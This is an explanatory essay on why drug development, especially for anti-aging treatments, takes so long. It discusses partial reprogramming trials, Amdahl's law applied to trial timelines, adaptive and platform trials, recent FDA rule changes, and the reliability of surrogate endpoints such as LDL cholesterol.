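Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same DNA, and chemical marks on that DNA help determine which genes each cell uses. These marks change with age. Shinya Yamanaka, a Japanese researcher, found that switching on four genes could return an adult cell almost to the state of an embryonic stem cell. This is dangerous in a living animal because cells that lose their specialized identity can die or form tumors. Partial reprogramming means switching on the genes only briefly, in the hope that an old nerve cell, for example,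 will behave like a young one and still be a nerve cell.

The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair and his colleagues dropped the gene most closely tied to cancer, c-Myc, and kept the other three. In 2020 they reported that this restored some vision in old mice and in mice with glaucoma. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, developed ER-100 from that work. One AAV carries the three genes into the eye, and another carries the gene for a protein that turns them on only while the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic. Patients take it for 56 days.

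In Ledford's *World-first* (2026), the longevity researcher Matt Kaeberlein says the technology's "potential for catastrophic side effects is high." He thinks the eye is probably a good place to start, because side effects there are less likely to kill anyone. The antibiotic switch also limits how long the cells are exposed. But if a cell has already turned cancerous, stopping the antibiotic may not make it normal again.

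ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*, lists up to 18 patients, 12 with glaucoma and six with NAION, a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. News reports often give the total as 12. At each new dose, one patient goes first, and a safety board reviews 28 days of results before two more receive it. Everyone makes ten visits in the first six months and then one a year until year five. The trial excludes people who have had cancer in the past five years, apart from one mild skin cancer. That is prudent, but many older people who would want rejuvenation have had cancer.

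Life Biosciences (2026) announced in January that the FDA had cleared the trial, and in October it presented results from the first three patients, all on the lower dose. There were no serious side effects in 56 days. Лищук (2026), in *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой*, reports that two of the three could see lights more than four decibels fainter than before at 28% or more of the points tested. The safety board recommended tripling the dose. In *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (2026), the physician John Griffin still cited these as the latest results in late November.

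The results are encouraging but very limited. The trial has no control group, the patients know what they received, and scores on this eye test vary from day to day and can improve with practice. When none of three patients has a serious side effect, the exact version of the rule of three (the shortcut fails for tiny groups) gives a 95% upper limit of 63% for the risk of one. If all 18 patients reach year five without a cancer, the five-year risk could still be as high as 15%.

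Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about the rest of the body, because the nerve cells that ER-100 targets don't divide, and cancer mostly arises in cells that do. Johnny Kim, who studies regeneration in Germany, has warned that reprogramming a large organ such as the heart could kill neighboring cells or turn them cancerous. Rejuvenating a whole person would require separate trials and more years of follow-up.

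### Predicting harm from mechanism

An optimist could reply that people have to wait for late harms only because they don't understand the body well enough. A scientist or AI that knew exactly what a drug did to every tissue could predict a cancer without waiting for it to appear.

Researchers have sometimes been able to anticipate a possible late harm without waiting for it to appear. In the 1990s the company Geron hoped to fight aging by activating telomerase, an enzyme that lets cells keep dividing. But about 90% of human cancers also use telomerase to keep dividing. *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (Kim and Burch, 2026) recounts that Geron never ran a human trial of the idea against aging and turned to blocking the enzyme to treat cancer. Nobody had to wait 20 years for tumors to appear, but without a trial it is unknown whether they would have, so Geron may have abandoned something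 useful.

The leukemias after gene therapy best support the optimist's view. Biologists already knew that similar viruses cause leukemia in animals by inserting themselves beside growth genes. They thought the risk was remote, but a quarter of the boys developed leukemia. Better knowledge of where the virus tends to insert itself could have corrected that estimate. It might also have revealed the danger of Skysona, a gene therapy whose virus still carried a powerful genetic switch that researchers now suspect of activating nearby genes. Doctors can also sequence a patient's blood cells to see whether the descendants of one altered cell are taking over, which sometimes gives a warning before cancer develops.

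By the 1940s, scientists knew that estrogens could cause tumors in mice and that giving them to pregnant rats could deform the offspring. That should have been enough to stop doctors from using DES after 1953, when they had good evidence that it didn't work. But hardly anyone could have predicted from first principles that it would cause a rare vaginal cancer 20 years later. Researchers eventually produced similar cancers within about 18 months in mice exposed around birth. Such an experiment could have revealed the risk nearly two decades earlier, if someone had thought to run it.

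The hormone trial is the hardest for the optimist to explain. Doctors had expected hormones to protect the heart, partly because they improve cholesterol levels. The extra breast cancers were less surprising, because estrogen makes many breast tumors grow. But in a parallel trial, the same investigators gave estrogen alone to 10,739 women who had had hysterectomies, and over about 20 years those women had 22% fewer breast cancers than the placebo group. The theory that correctly predicted more breast cancer from the combination would have wrongly predicted more from estrogen alone. A much better theory might get both right, but researchers would need results like these to know that it was better.

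Predicting that a drug is safe is harder than predicting that it is dangerous, because one plausible route to cancer is enough to justify a warning, but declaring a drug safe requires ruling out every route to harm, including those biologists haven't discovered. Laboratory tests on human tissue, including organ chips (small devices lined with living cells), can rule out some routes, but they can't easily rule out a harm that takes 20 years to develop in a whole body.

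People who expect to die soon can reasonably ignore some of these harms. A cancer that takes 30 years to develop hardly matters to an 85-year-old with six years left, but it would matter a great deal if the treatment gave that person 50 more years.

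## Where the years of drug development go, and what adaptive trials save

A new drug usually takes more than a decade to get from an idea to a pharmacy. Much of that time is spent choosing molecules, negotiating with hospitals, looking for volunteers and reading applications, rather than waiting for a benefit or a harm to appear in a patient. Better tools, more money or different rules could speed up all of those tasks.

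### From a target to an approved drug

Scientists usually begin by choosing a target, such as a protein whose activity they want to block. They then make and test molecules until one looks good enough to try in people. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that this takes about four and a half years, followed by about a year of safety tests in animals. The trade group BIO and two data firms measured how long the later stages took from 2011 to 2020.

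| Stage | Average years | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 91% |

The four stages add up to 10.5 years, and only about one drug in 13 gets through them all.

Most patients in a phase 2 trial take the drug for weeks or months, and few take it for close to 3.6 years. Before the first patient enrolls, the investigators often spend months writing a protocol, getting an ethics committee to approve it and signing a contract with each hospital. Then they have to find people who have the right disease and are willing to join.

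Slow recruitment lengthened SELECT, the semaglutide trial. The investigators took 29 months to enroll everyone, so average follow-up was about 40 months in a trial that lasted 56. If everyone had joined on the first day, they could have collected the same number of person-years about 16 months sooner.

Some of the waiting in the early stages is biological. For a drug that people will take for years, companies normally dose rats for six months and dogs or monkeys for nine. They also test for cancers in rats over two years, but usually while the human trials are running.

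The next table uses invented figures to show how the time might be spent in a 12-year program to develop a drug for a chronic disease. The program is somewhat quicker than average. Each row for the human trials combines all three phases.

| Stage | Years | Biological waiting | What takes up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 | 1.25 | Choosing a target, making molecules |
| Animal safety tests | 1 | 0.75 | Manufacturing, examining tissue |
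| Trial start-up | 1.5 | 0 | Protocols, ethics review, contracts |
| Recruitment | 2 | 0 | Finding eligible volunteers |
| Treatment and follow-up | 3 | 3 | |
| Analysis | 0.5 | 0 | Checking data, writing the application |
| Review | 1 | 0 | The regulator's reading and questions |
| Total | 12 | 5 | |

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

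1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In the imaginary program, five of the 12 years are biological waiting, so *p* is 7/12. Doing all the other work twice as fast would shorten the program to 8.5 years, a 1.4-fold speed-up. Doing that work ten times as fast would shorten the program to 5.7 years, and any further improvement could save at most another 0.7 years. Even if an AI did the work instantly, the program would still take five years, so the speed-up can never exceed 12/5, or 2.4.

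The greatest possible speed-up is smaller for a drug against aging. If treatment and follow-up took ten years instead of three, the program would take 19 years, 12 of them biological waiting, and could be sped up by a factor of at most about 1.6.

This is a precise version of Kelly's argument, but it assumes the five years of waiting are fixed. A trustworthy early measurement would shorten the wait and raise the limit. The law also concerns only how long one program takes, and most programs fail. If better science doubled the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 58%, twice as many drugs would reach the market without any trial becoming shorter. Patients might then get a working drug after fewer attempts, which would reduce *n*, the number of successive rounds.

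So far there is only a little evidence that AI does this. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, based on only ten or so drugs.

### Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug

Rentosertib, a drug from the AI drug-design company Insilico Medicine, is the best-documented example of discovery speeding up while trials don't. It is intended for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills most patients within about five years of diagnosis.

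In 2019 the company's software identified the enzyme TNIK as a target. By February 2021, about 18 months later, the company had made and tested fewer than 80 molecules and chosen one to develop. It gave the first volunteer a tiny dose that November, began phase 1 early in 2022 and began treating patients in phase 2 in mid-2023.

The trial gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and six aging clocks later gave younger readings for the treated patients (Öz, 2026, *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*). Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while the placebo group lost 20 milliliters. The result is promising, but only 18 people took that dose.

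Insilico Medicine announced the phase 2 results in November 2024 and announced on September 9, 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in phase 3 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). By then, more than three years had passed since the first phase 2 patient began a 12-week course of treatment. Some of that time presumably went to useful planning, but very little of it was spent waiting for biological effects to appear.

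According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the phase 3 trial is to enroll 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals. They will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks while investigators measure how fast their lung capacity declines. Approval will probably take another three to four years, even if all goes well. If recruitment takes 18 months, the last patient will finish treatment after two and a half years, and analysis and review could easily add another year.

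Approval in 2029 or 2030 would come ten or eleven years after the software chose the target. By Paul and colleagues' estimate, the company saved about three years by completing discovery roughly three times as fast as usual. If the whole program would otherwise have taken 13 or 14 years, that saving makes it only about 1.3 times as fast.

Rentosertib's human trials and review will probably last eight years or more, so Kelly could reasonably cite it as a case of clever software held up by slow trials. But no patient in phases 2 and 3 takes the drug for more than 15 months in total, so most of the delay could in principle be avoided. The trials can be fairly short because lung fibrosis gets measurably worse within a year, much faster than normal aging.

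### What COVID-19 vaccines could and couldn't skip

Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. Moderna and its partners in the US government had settled on a vaccine design by January 13, and a volunteer received the first dose on March 16. Pfizer and BioNTech, who were developing a similar vaccine, started their main trial on July 27. The FDA authorized their vaccine on December 11, eleven months after the genome was published, compared with about four years for the previous record holder, the mumps vaccine.

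Designing the Moderna vaccine took about three days, so even an infinitely intelligent designer could have saved no more than that at that step. The designers worked that fast because other researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and learning how to deliver genetic instructions to cells.

Most of the time saved came from doing things in parallel. A company would normally finish one phase, study the results and find money for the next before preparing it. Pfizer and BioNTech put all three phases under one protocol and started the large trial while still following the early volunteers. Manufacturers made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments took on much of the financial risk. Regulators began reading data before the applications were complete. This was expensive, and some of the money went to vaccines that failed, but it didn't require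 following volunteers for less time.

The rules of the Pfizer trial made two waits unavoidable. Participants had their two injections three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them to be followed for two months after the second. Together these waits took up about 12 of the 20 weeks between the start of the main trial and authorization.

Proof that the vaccine worked came quickly because infection was common and the effect was very large. More than 43,000 people took part. Of the first 170 to fall ill at least a week after their second injection, 162 were in the placebo group and eight were in the vaccine group. Some researchers had proposed deliberately infecting volunteers to get an answer even sooner, but there is no equivalent way to give volunteers 30 years of aging.

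In December 2020, nobody could yet know how well the vaccine would protect people after a year, because nobody had been vaccinated that long. Heart inflammation, a rare side effect, came to light in 2021. An early American count found about one case per 25,000 second doses in males aged 12 to 29. By the rule of three, a trial with about 22,000 people in the vaccine group could not have ruled out a risk below about one in 7,000, even if none of them had developed the condition.

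### Looking at the results early

In an adaptive trial, investigators change the design as results come in, following rules set in advance. The oldest and most common rule lets them stop early if the answer is already clear.

Researchers who want to be able to stop a trial early set a stricter threshold than the usual 5% test each time they check the results before the end. If they used the 5% test at five equally spaced checks, the chance that a useless drug passes at least once would rise from 5% to 14%.

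In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a popular set of thresholds that start extremely strict and relax later. With five looks at the data, investigators stop at the first look only if a useless drug would produce a difference that large no more than about five times in a million. By the last look the threshold is 4.1%, close to the usual 5%, so they lose very little by having looked earlier.

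A trial that needs 630 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8 might take one early look at the data after 315. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, it can stop for benefit at that point only if the p-value is below about 0.5%. If the drug cuts mortality by 20%, the trial has only about a 21% chance of stopping halfway. If the drug cuts mortality by 30%, more than the investigators expected, the chance rises to 64%.

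Early looks at the data are more useful for abandoning ineffective drugs. If investigators stop a trial when the treated group is doing no better than the control group at the halfway point, they will stop half of all trials of useless drugs, but wrongly abandon a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 only about 2% of the time. Since most drugs fail, this could free a lot of money and volunteers for other trials.

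Trials that stop early because the drug appears to work tend to exaggerate its benefit, since investigators are most likely to stop when luck has made the drug look better than it is. These trials also produce less evidence about late harms, a serious drawback for a drug that healthy people might take for decades.

### Giving more patients the better drug

With response-adaptive allocation, investigators also change each new patient's chance of getting each treatment, based on the results so far. Suppose drug A has worked in 12 of its first 20 patients and drug B in 6 of 20. The next patient might then have a 70% chance of getting A. Assignment is still random, so some patients still get B, and its results can improve if the early ones were bad luck.

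This appeals to patients, but it doesn't necessarily produce an answer sooner. With a single drug and a control group, an even split is close to the most efficient. If 80% of patients get the drug and 20% the placebo, the trial has to record about 56% more deaths than with equal groups. The method makes more sense when a trial compares many drugs and the investigators want to drop the poor ones quickly.

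I-SPY 2, an American breast cancer trial that began in 2010, worked this way. Patients received standard chemotherapy, alone or with an experimental treatment, before surgeons removed their tumors. About six months after treatment began, pathologists checked whether any invasive cancer remained. A computer used these results to assign new patients more often to the treatments that had done best against their subtype of tumor. A treatment "graduated" when its predicted chance of success in a 300-patient phase 3 trial reached 85%.

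The combination of veliparib and carboplatin was one of the first treatments to graduate from I-SPY 2. The trial tested it in only 72 patients and compared them with 44 controls. In triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three usual drug targets, the trial's model estimated that the cancer would disappear in 51% of patients on the combination and 26% of those on standard treatment. It predicted an 88% chance of success in phase 3.

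A phase 3 trial called BrighTNess then gave 634 patients chemotherapy with both drugs, with carboplatin alone or with neither. The cancer disappeared in 53% of patients who got both drugs, 58% of those who got carboplatin without veliparib and 31% of those who got neither. So I-SPY 2 had been right that the combination worked, although adding veliparib had not helped. I-SPY 2 had needed very few patients to make its prediction, but it couldn't show which drug worked because it had never tested them separately.

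### Sharing a control group

Testing five drugs in five separate trials, each with 500 treated patients and 500 in a control group, takes 5,000 people. If all five drugs share one control group of 500, it takes 3,000. A platform trial uses this arrangement and can also drop drugs and add new ones without setting up a new trial each time. Investigators should normally compare a drug added later only with control patients who joined during the same period, because standard care may have changed.

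The British trial RECOVERY is the most famous platform trial. Its investigators drafted the protocol on March 10, 2020 and enrolled their first COVID-19 patient nine days later. They kept the paperwork short and used 28-day mortality as the main outcome. Patients received the usual hospital care, either alone or with one of several cheap existing drugs. By June, more than 11,000 people had joined at about 175 hospitals.

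On June 16, 89 days after the first patient joined, the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a common steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 482 of 2,104 patients on the drug had died (22.9%), compared with 1,110 of 4,321 on usual care (25.7%). Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Earlier that month, the investigators had announced that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were already giving to patients, didn't reduce deaths. Mortality was 27.0% with it and 25.0% without it.

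RECOVERY went from protocol to first patient in nine days, which shows that much of the usual start-up time is unnecessary. It also avoided the waste of running many trials that are too small. Bugin and Woodcock, two FDA officials, examined 2,895 treatment groups in COVID-19 trials and reported in 2021 that only about 5% belonged to trials that were randomized and large enough to give a useful answer.

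But RECOVERY was quick mainly because so many patients died within four weeks. They were dying at nearly 200 times the rate of average American 70-year-olds. If the investigators had enrolled 11,000 healthy 70-year-olds just as efficiently, only about 17 would have died in the first 28 days, too few to show whether any of the drugs worked.

### When everyone has joined before the results arrive

Most adaptive methods need early patients' results to decide what to do with later patients. I-SPY 2 had each patient's outcome after about six months and kept recruiting for years. In a survival trial of healthy people, recruitment would probably finish long before enough participants had died to give useful results.

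Suppose investigators recruit 3,500 people aged about 70 at a steady rate over two years to test a drug that immediately cuts mortality by 20%. When the last person joins, average follow-up is one year and about 63 people have died, perhaps 28 on the drug and 35 on the placebo. A useless drug would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. These deaths give the computer no good basis for favoring either group, and everyone has already been assigned. Slower recruitment would allow more deaths to accumulate while people were still being assigned, but it would lengthen the trial.

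The investigators could still stop the trial early. If deaths continued at the same rate, there would be 315 after about six years and all 630 after about 11, so a clear result halfway would save five years. The chance of that is still only about one in five.

Early looks work much worse for a drug that slows aging. If it slows aging by 20% from the age of 70, a ten-year trial needs about 14,000 people. After five years, the drug's effect would be so small that the trial would have only about a 2% chance of passing the O'Brien–Fleming threshold. If the investigators abandoned drugs that looked no better than placebo at that point, they would wrongly reject this one about 18% of the time. They would have to weaken the rule or apply it later, and either would reduce the savings.

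Shared control groups remain useful. A platform trial could test five anti-aging drugs over the same ten years, whereas five trials run one after another would take 50. It would also save money, and could add a sixth drug without the months needed to start a new trial. But people on the sixth drug would still need ten years of follow-up, however long the control group had been running.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

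Regulators have recently become more willing to accept these methods, although most of the changes are still drafts or pilots. In its draft E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) accepts that adaptive designs can speed up development without lowering standards. Companies would still have to control the rate of false positives and protect the integrity of the trial, according to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*.

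Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reported that drug companies welcomed the draft E20 guideline overall but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than an ordinary one. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists only the guideline on good clinical practice as final from the council's June 2026 meeting, so E20 was still a draft that summer. The next meeting was due in November.

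The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (January 2026) covers using Bayesian analysis to reach a trial's main conclusion. In a Bayesian analysis, investigators start with an estimate of how well a drug works, based on earlier evidence, and update it as results arrive. The guidance also covers "borrowing" data from earlier trials as part of such an analysis. For example, investigators who already know how often similar patients die might use a smaller control group.

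Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that companies must justify their starting assumptions and set the criteria for success in advance. This is sensible because an optimistic enough starting estimate could make almost any drug look good. For a new anti-aging drug, investigators can learn from old data how untreated people age, but not what ten years on the drug will do.

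Another change is to require fewer pivotal trials, the large ones on which the FDA bases its decision. The FDA traditionally wanted two. A useless drug has about a one-in-40 chance of appearing to help in one trial, but only one in 1,600 of doing so in two. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argued that one good trial with other supporting evidence should normally be enough. Makary was head of the FDA at the time.

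Both men have since left, and RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that the acting commissioner has disowned some policies they announced in journals. The one-trial policy has a firmer basis. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that the agency put it into revised draft guidance in June 2026 and took comments until September 22. The draft generally requires either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong supporting evidence, and allows for larger, longer or additional trials when needed for safety.

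The policy will probably save less time than it appears to. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 onward, one was already the most common number of studies behind an approval. Companies that run two pivotal trials often run them at the same time, so dropping one reduces costs and the number of volunteers needed but saves few years. Critics in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* also worry that a single trial could miss risks in drugs for large populations, and the population for an anti-aging drug would be among the largest.

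The FDA is also trying to follow trials while they run. In April 2026 it announced two pilots, an AstraZeneca trial in lymphoma and an Amgen trial in lung cancer. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026), a software platform collects the data and reports important signals to the company and the agency together. The FDA has received and checked signals from the AstraZeneca trial, but at the time of the announcement it was still choosing hospitals for the Amgen trial.

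The FDA's chief AI officer says that using real-time data and AI in drug trials could save "months, if not years" (Bloomberg Law, *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI*, 2026). It might, if companies could move from one phase to the next without stopping to compile and submit everything. Rentosertib spent nearly two years between its phase 2 results and its first phase 3 patient. But getting data faster would not shorten the time it takes for tumors to shrink or people to age.

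The agency also wants to shorten the period before a trial begins. In June, the FDA (2026) published clearer instructions on the manufacturing data it needs before phase 1, which it says can save companies six to 12 months. But BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that the biggest changes are still to come. One of them, a single ethics board for industry trials at several hospitals, requires formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year.

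At the other end of the process, Makary introduced vouchers that aim to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months, and the scheme has continued after he left. Fidler (2026), in *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill*, reports that the FDA used it to approve Merck's pill, Lipfendra, in July. Even if the FDA reviewed every drug instantly, the imaginary 12-year program would still take 11 years. Merck probably saved more time by winning approval on evidence that the pill lowers cholesterol, while its trial of whether the pill prevents heart attacks was still running.

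## Surrogate endpoints: measuring something faster than death

Merck relied on a surrogate endpoint, a biomarker that stands in for the outcome patients care about, to win approval for its cholesterol pill Lipfendra (enlicitide). The FDA (2026) based its decision on two trials with 3,207 adults, and the main measure in both was the percentage change in LDL cholesterol after 24 weeks. Merck began a separate trial measuring heart attacks and strokes in 2023. It should finish in November 2029, according to *The Benefits and Limits of Enlicitide, With Ninel Hovnanians, MD* (Hovnanians, 2026).

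A good surrogate endpoint allows a trial to be smaller as well as shorter. In the larger of the two trials, LDL started at an average of 96 mg/dl, with a standard deviation of 39, and enlicitide lowered it by roughly 54 mg/dl more than the placebo did. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, about ten people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. Everyone who takes the pill has an LDL reading after a few weeks, whereas most people in a survival trial are still alive at the end and so add little information. Merck enrolled 2,909 people in the LDL trial, which also gave it a better chance of noticing side effects. The trial measuring heart attacks and strokes has about 14,500 participants.

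If aging had a surrogate endpoint as good as LDL cholesterol is for heart disease, each round of human testing might take one year instead of ten. That would remove most of the waiting that Kelly's argument depends on.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition, under which a biomarker is a valid surrogate for a treatment if testing whether the treatment affects the biomarker is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He gave four conditions for checking this. In these, *Z* is the treatment, *S* is the surrogate, *T* is the true outcome, and P(*T* | *S*) is the probability of each outcome among people with a given value of the surrogate.

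1. The treatment changes the surrogate: P(*S* | *Z*) ≠ P(*S*).
2. The treatment changes the true outcome: P(*T* | *Z*) ≠ P(*T*).
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome: P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*).
4. Once you know someone's surrogate value, knowing whether they had the treatment tells you nothing more about their outcome: P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose half of a group of untreated patients have low blood pressure and a 5% risk of dying within ten years, and the other half have high blood pressure and a 15% risk, so 10% die overall. A drug raises the share with low blood pressure to 80%. If the fourth condition holds, deaths fall to 7% (80% of 5% plus 20% of 15%). But if the drug also damages the liver, adding four percentage points to everyone's risk, 11% die. The harmful drug still meets the first three conditions, and investigators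 who measured only blood pressure would see the same improvement in both cases.

These conditions are hard to check. The second requires a treatment with a known effect on the true outcome, so someone must already have run the long trial. The fourth requires that no difference remain, but a trial that is too small can miss a real difference. Checking it also means comparing treated and untreated people who have the same reading, which undoes the randomization. A treated patient with a blood pressure of 130 may have spent years at 160, while an untreated patient with the same reading may have been at 130 all along.

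### How a drug can improve the reading and still kill

A drug usually does more than one thing:

```
drug → better biomarker     → fewer deaths
drug → some other effect    → more deaths
```

If a treatment's effect on the surrogate cuts deaths by 20% and its other effects raise them by 50%, the net result is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, or 20% more deaths. Changing the surrogate may also have no effect on deaths at all. Gray hair predicts death quite well in the general population because old people have more of it, but dyeing it doesn't lengthen life.

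The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Doctors were already prescribing them widely, and some thought it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. CAST first tested the drugs openly on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. It then randomized 1,498 of them to either the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or a placebo.

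After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though the surrogate had improved in all of these patients before the comparison began. The likely reason is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle.

Torcetrapib failed in a similar way. It blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL ("good" cholesterol) particles to LDL and similar particles. Pfizer tested it in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, all of whom also took a statin. After a year, HDL was 72% higher on torcetrapib and LDL was 25% lower. The fall in LDL alone would have been expected to reduce cardiovascular events by about 12%. Instead there were 25% more, and 93 people died on torcetrapib compared with 59 on the statin alone. Pfizer stopped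 the trial in December 2006.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Earlier trials had already found the rise in blood pressure, which might have worried a more suspicious reader of the data. But researchers had no reliable way to predict how a large improvement in cholesterol and a small rise in blood pressure would together affect the number of deaths, so they needed a trial that counted deaths.

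### Comparing effects across trials

Prentice's criteria apply to one treatment at a time. Statisticians have since developed a more practical test that uses many trials, and Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues published an influential version in 2000. In a simplified form, each trial is one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true outcome on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict a new drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. The line should pass near the point where both effects are zero, since otherwise a drug could affect the outcome without changing the surrogate.

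A surrogate can predict death among individual patients even if drugs that improve it don't prevent deaths. People with high HDL, for example, have fewer heart attacks. But when Matthias Briel and colleagues combined 108 trials in 2009 and adjusted for changes in LDL, they found that drugs that raised HDL more did not prevent more deaths.

Colon cancer is a more successful example. Daniel Sargent and colleagues collected 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery, with 20,898 patients, and reported in 2005 that a treatment's effect on relapses and deaths within three years closely predicted its effect on survival at five years (the correlation was about 0.9). Later trials could therefore report two years sooner, a modest but useful gain. The researchers could establish this only because others had spent about two decades running the longer trials. The relationship can also change as doctors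 get better at treating relapses. Patients then live longer after a relapse, so preventing one may take more years to show up as a life saved.

Each trial, however large, gives only one point, so ten points require ten trials. Preferably, the trials test treatments that differ in how well they work, because drugs with the same effect would produce a cluster of points instead of a line.

### Why doctors trust LDL

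LDL cholesterol is the best-supported surrogate for a common disease of old age. Part of the evidence comes from genetics, because people inherit their genes more or less at random, before they make any choices about diet or medical care. A gene that lowers LDL therefore works a little like a lifelong randomized trial. In 2006, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported on 85 Black Americans who had a broken copy of the gene for PCSK9, a protein that makes the liver remove less LDL from the blood. Their LDL was 28% lower than that of Black participants without the mutation. Over 15 years, one of the 85 developed coronary heart disease, compared with nearly 10% of those without the mutation.

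The rest of the evidence comes from trials. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol. Seven years later, a Scandinavian trial of another statin, simvastatin, in 4,444 patients with heart disease showed that it also reduced deaths. Over about five years, 182 people died on the drug and 256 on placebo. Later trials found that drugs that lower LDL in different ways, such as ezetimibe (which blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut) and bempedoic acid (which acts in the liver), reduce cardiovascular events too.

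In 2016, Michael Silverman and colleagues combined 49 trials with 312,175 participants. Lowering LDL by 1 mmol/l, or about 38 mg/dl, cut major vascular events by 23% with statins and by 25% with diet, surgery and other drugs that also help the liver clear LDL. How people lowered their LDL didn't seem to matter much. Kausik Ray, a professor of public health at Imperial College London who has led several cholesterol trials, told Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that lowering LDL through five different pathways has now shown a benefit. Ray uses nearly the same figure, 22% for every 38 mg/dl.

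Enlicitide is therefore fairly likely to reduce cardiovascular events. It blocks PCSK9, as does evolocumab, an injected antibody that has been tested in two large outcome trials. By Ray's rule, lowering LDL by 54 mg/dl should eventually cut events by about 30%.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. In FOURIER, a trial of 27,564 patients, evolocumab lowered LDL by about as much as enlicitide does but reduced cardiovascular events by only 15% over a median of 2.2 years. The reduction was 12% in the first year and 19% after that, so the trial was probably too short to show the full effect.

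Deaths are even harder to predict. FOURIER recorded 444 deaths on evolocumab and 426 on placebo. In VESALIUS-CV, which followed 12,257 lower-risk patients for about twice as long, deaths were roughly 20% lower on the drug, but this didn't count as a formal finding under the trial's rules. If the best surrogate in medicine leaves this much doubt about deaths after tens of thousands of people have taken a drug, a new surrogate for aging will leave more.

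### Pelacarsen and obicetrapib

LDL's credibility as a surrogate endpoint owes much to drug trials and not just to genetics, as a trial reported in November 2026 shows. The trial tested a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle similar to LDL. Differences in people's Lp(a) levels are mostly inherited, and those with genes for high Lp(a) have more heart attacks. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% in a seven-year trial of more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease, but it did not delay heart attacks, strokes, urgent artery procedures or cardiovascular deaths, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

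This was a surprise, as Fidler (2026) also reported in *Novartis, Ionis drug failure spurs questions about an emerging class* when the news came out in September. In 2018, Stephen Burgess and colleagues had estimated from genetic data that lowering Lp(a) by about 100 mg/dl would do as much good as lowering LDL by 38 mg/dl. Everyone in the trial started with an Lp(a) of 70 mg/dl or above, so a 78% cut lowered it by at least 55 mg/dl in a typical participant. By the 2018 estimate, that should have reduced events by at least 13%.

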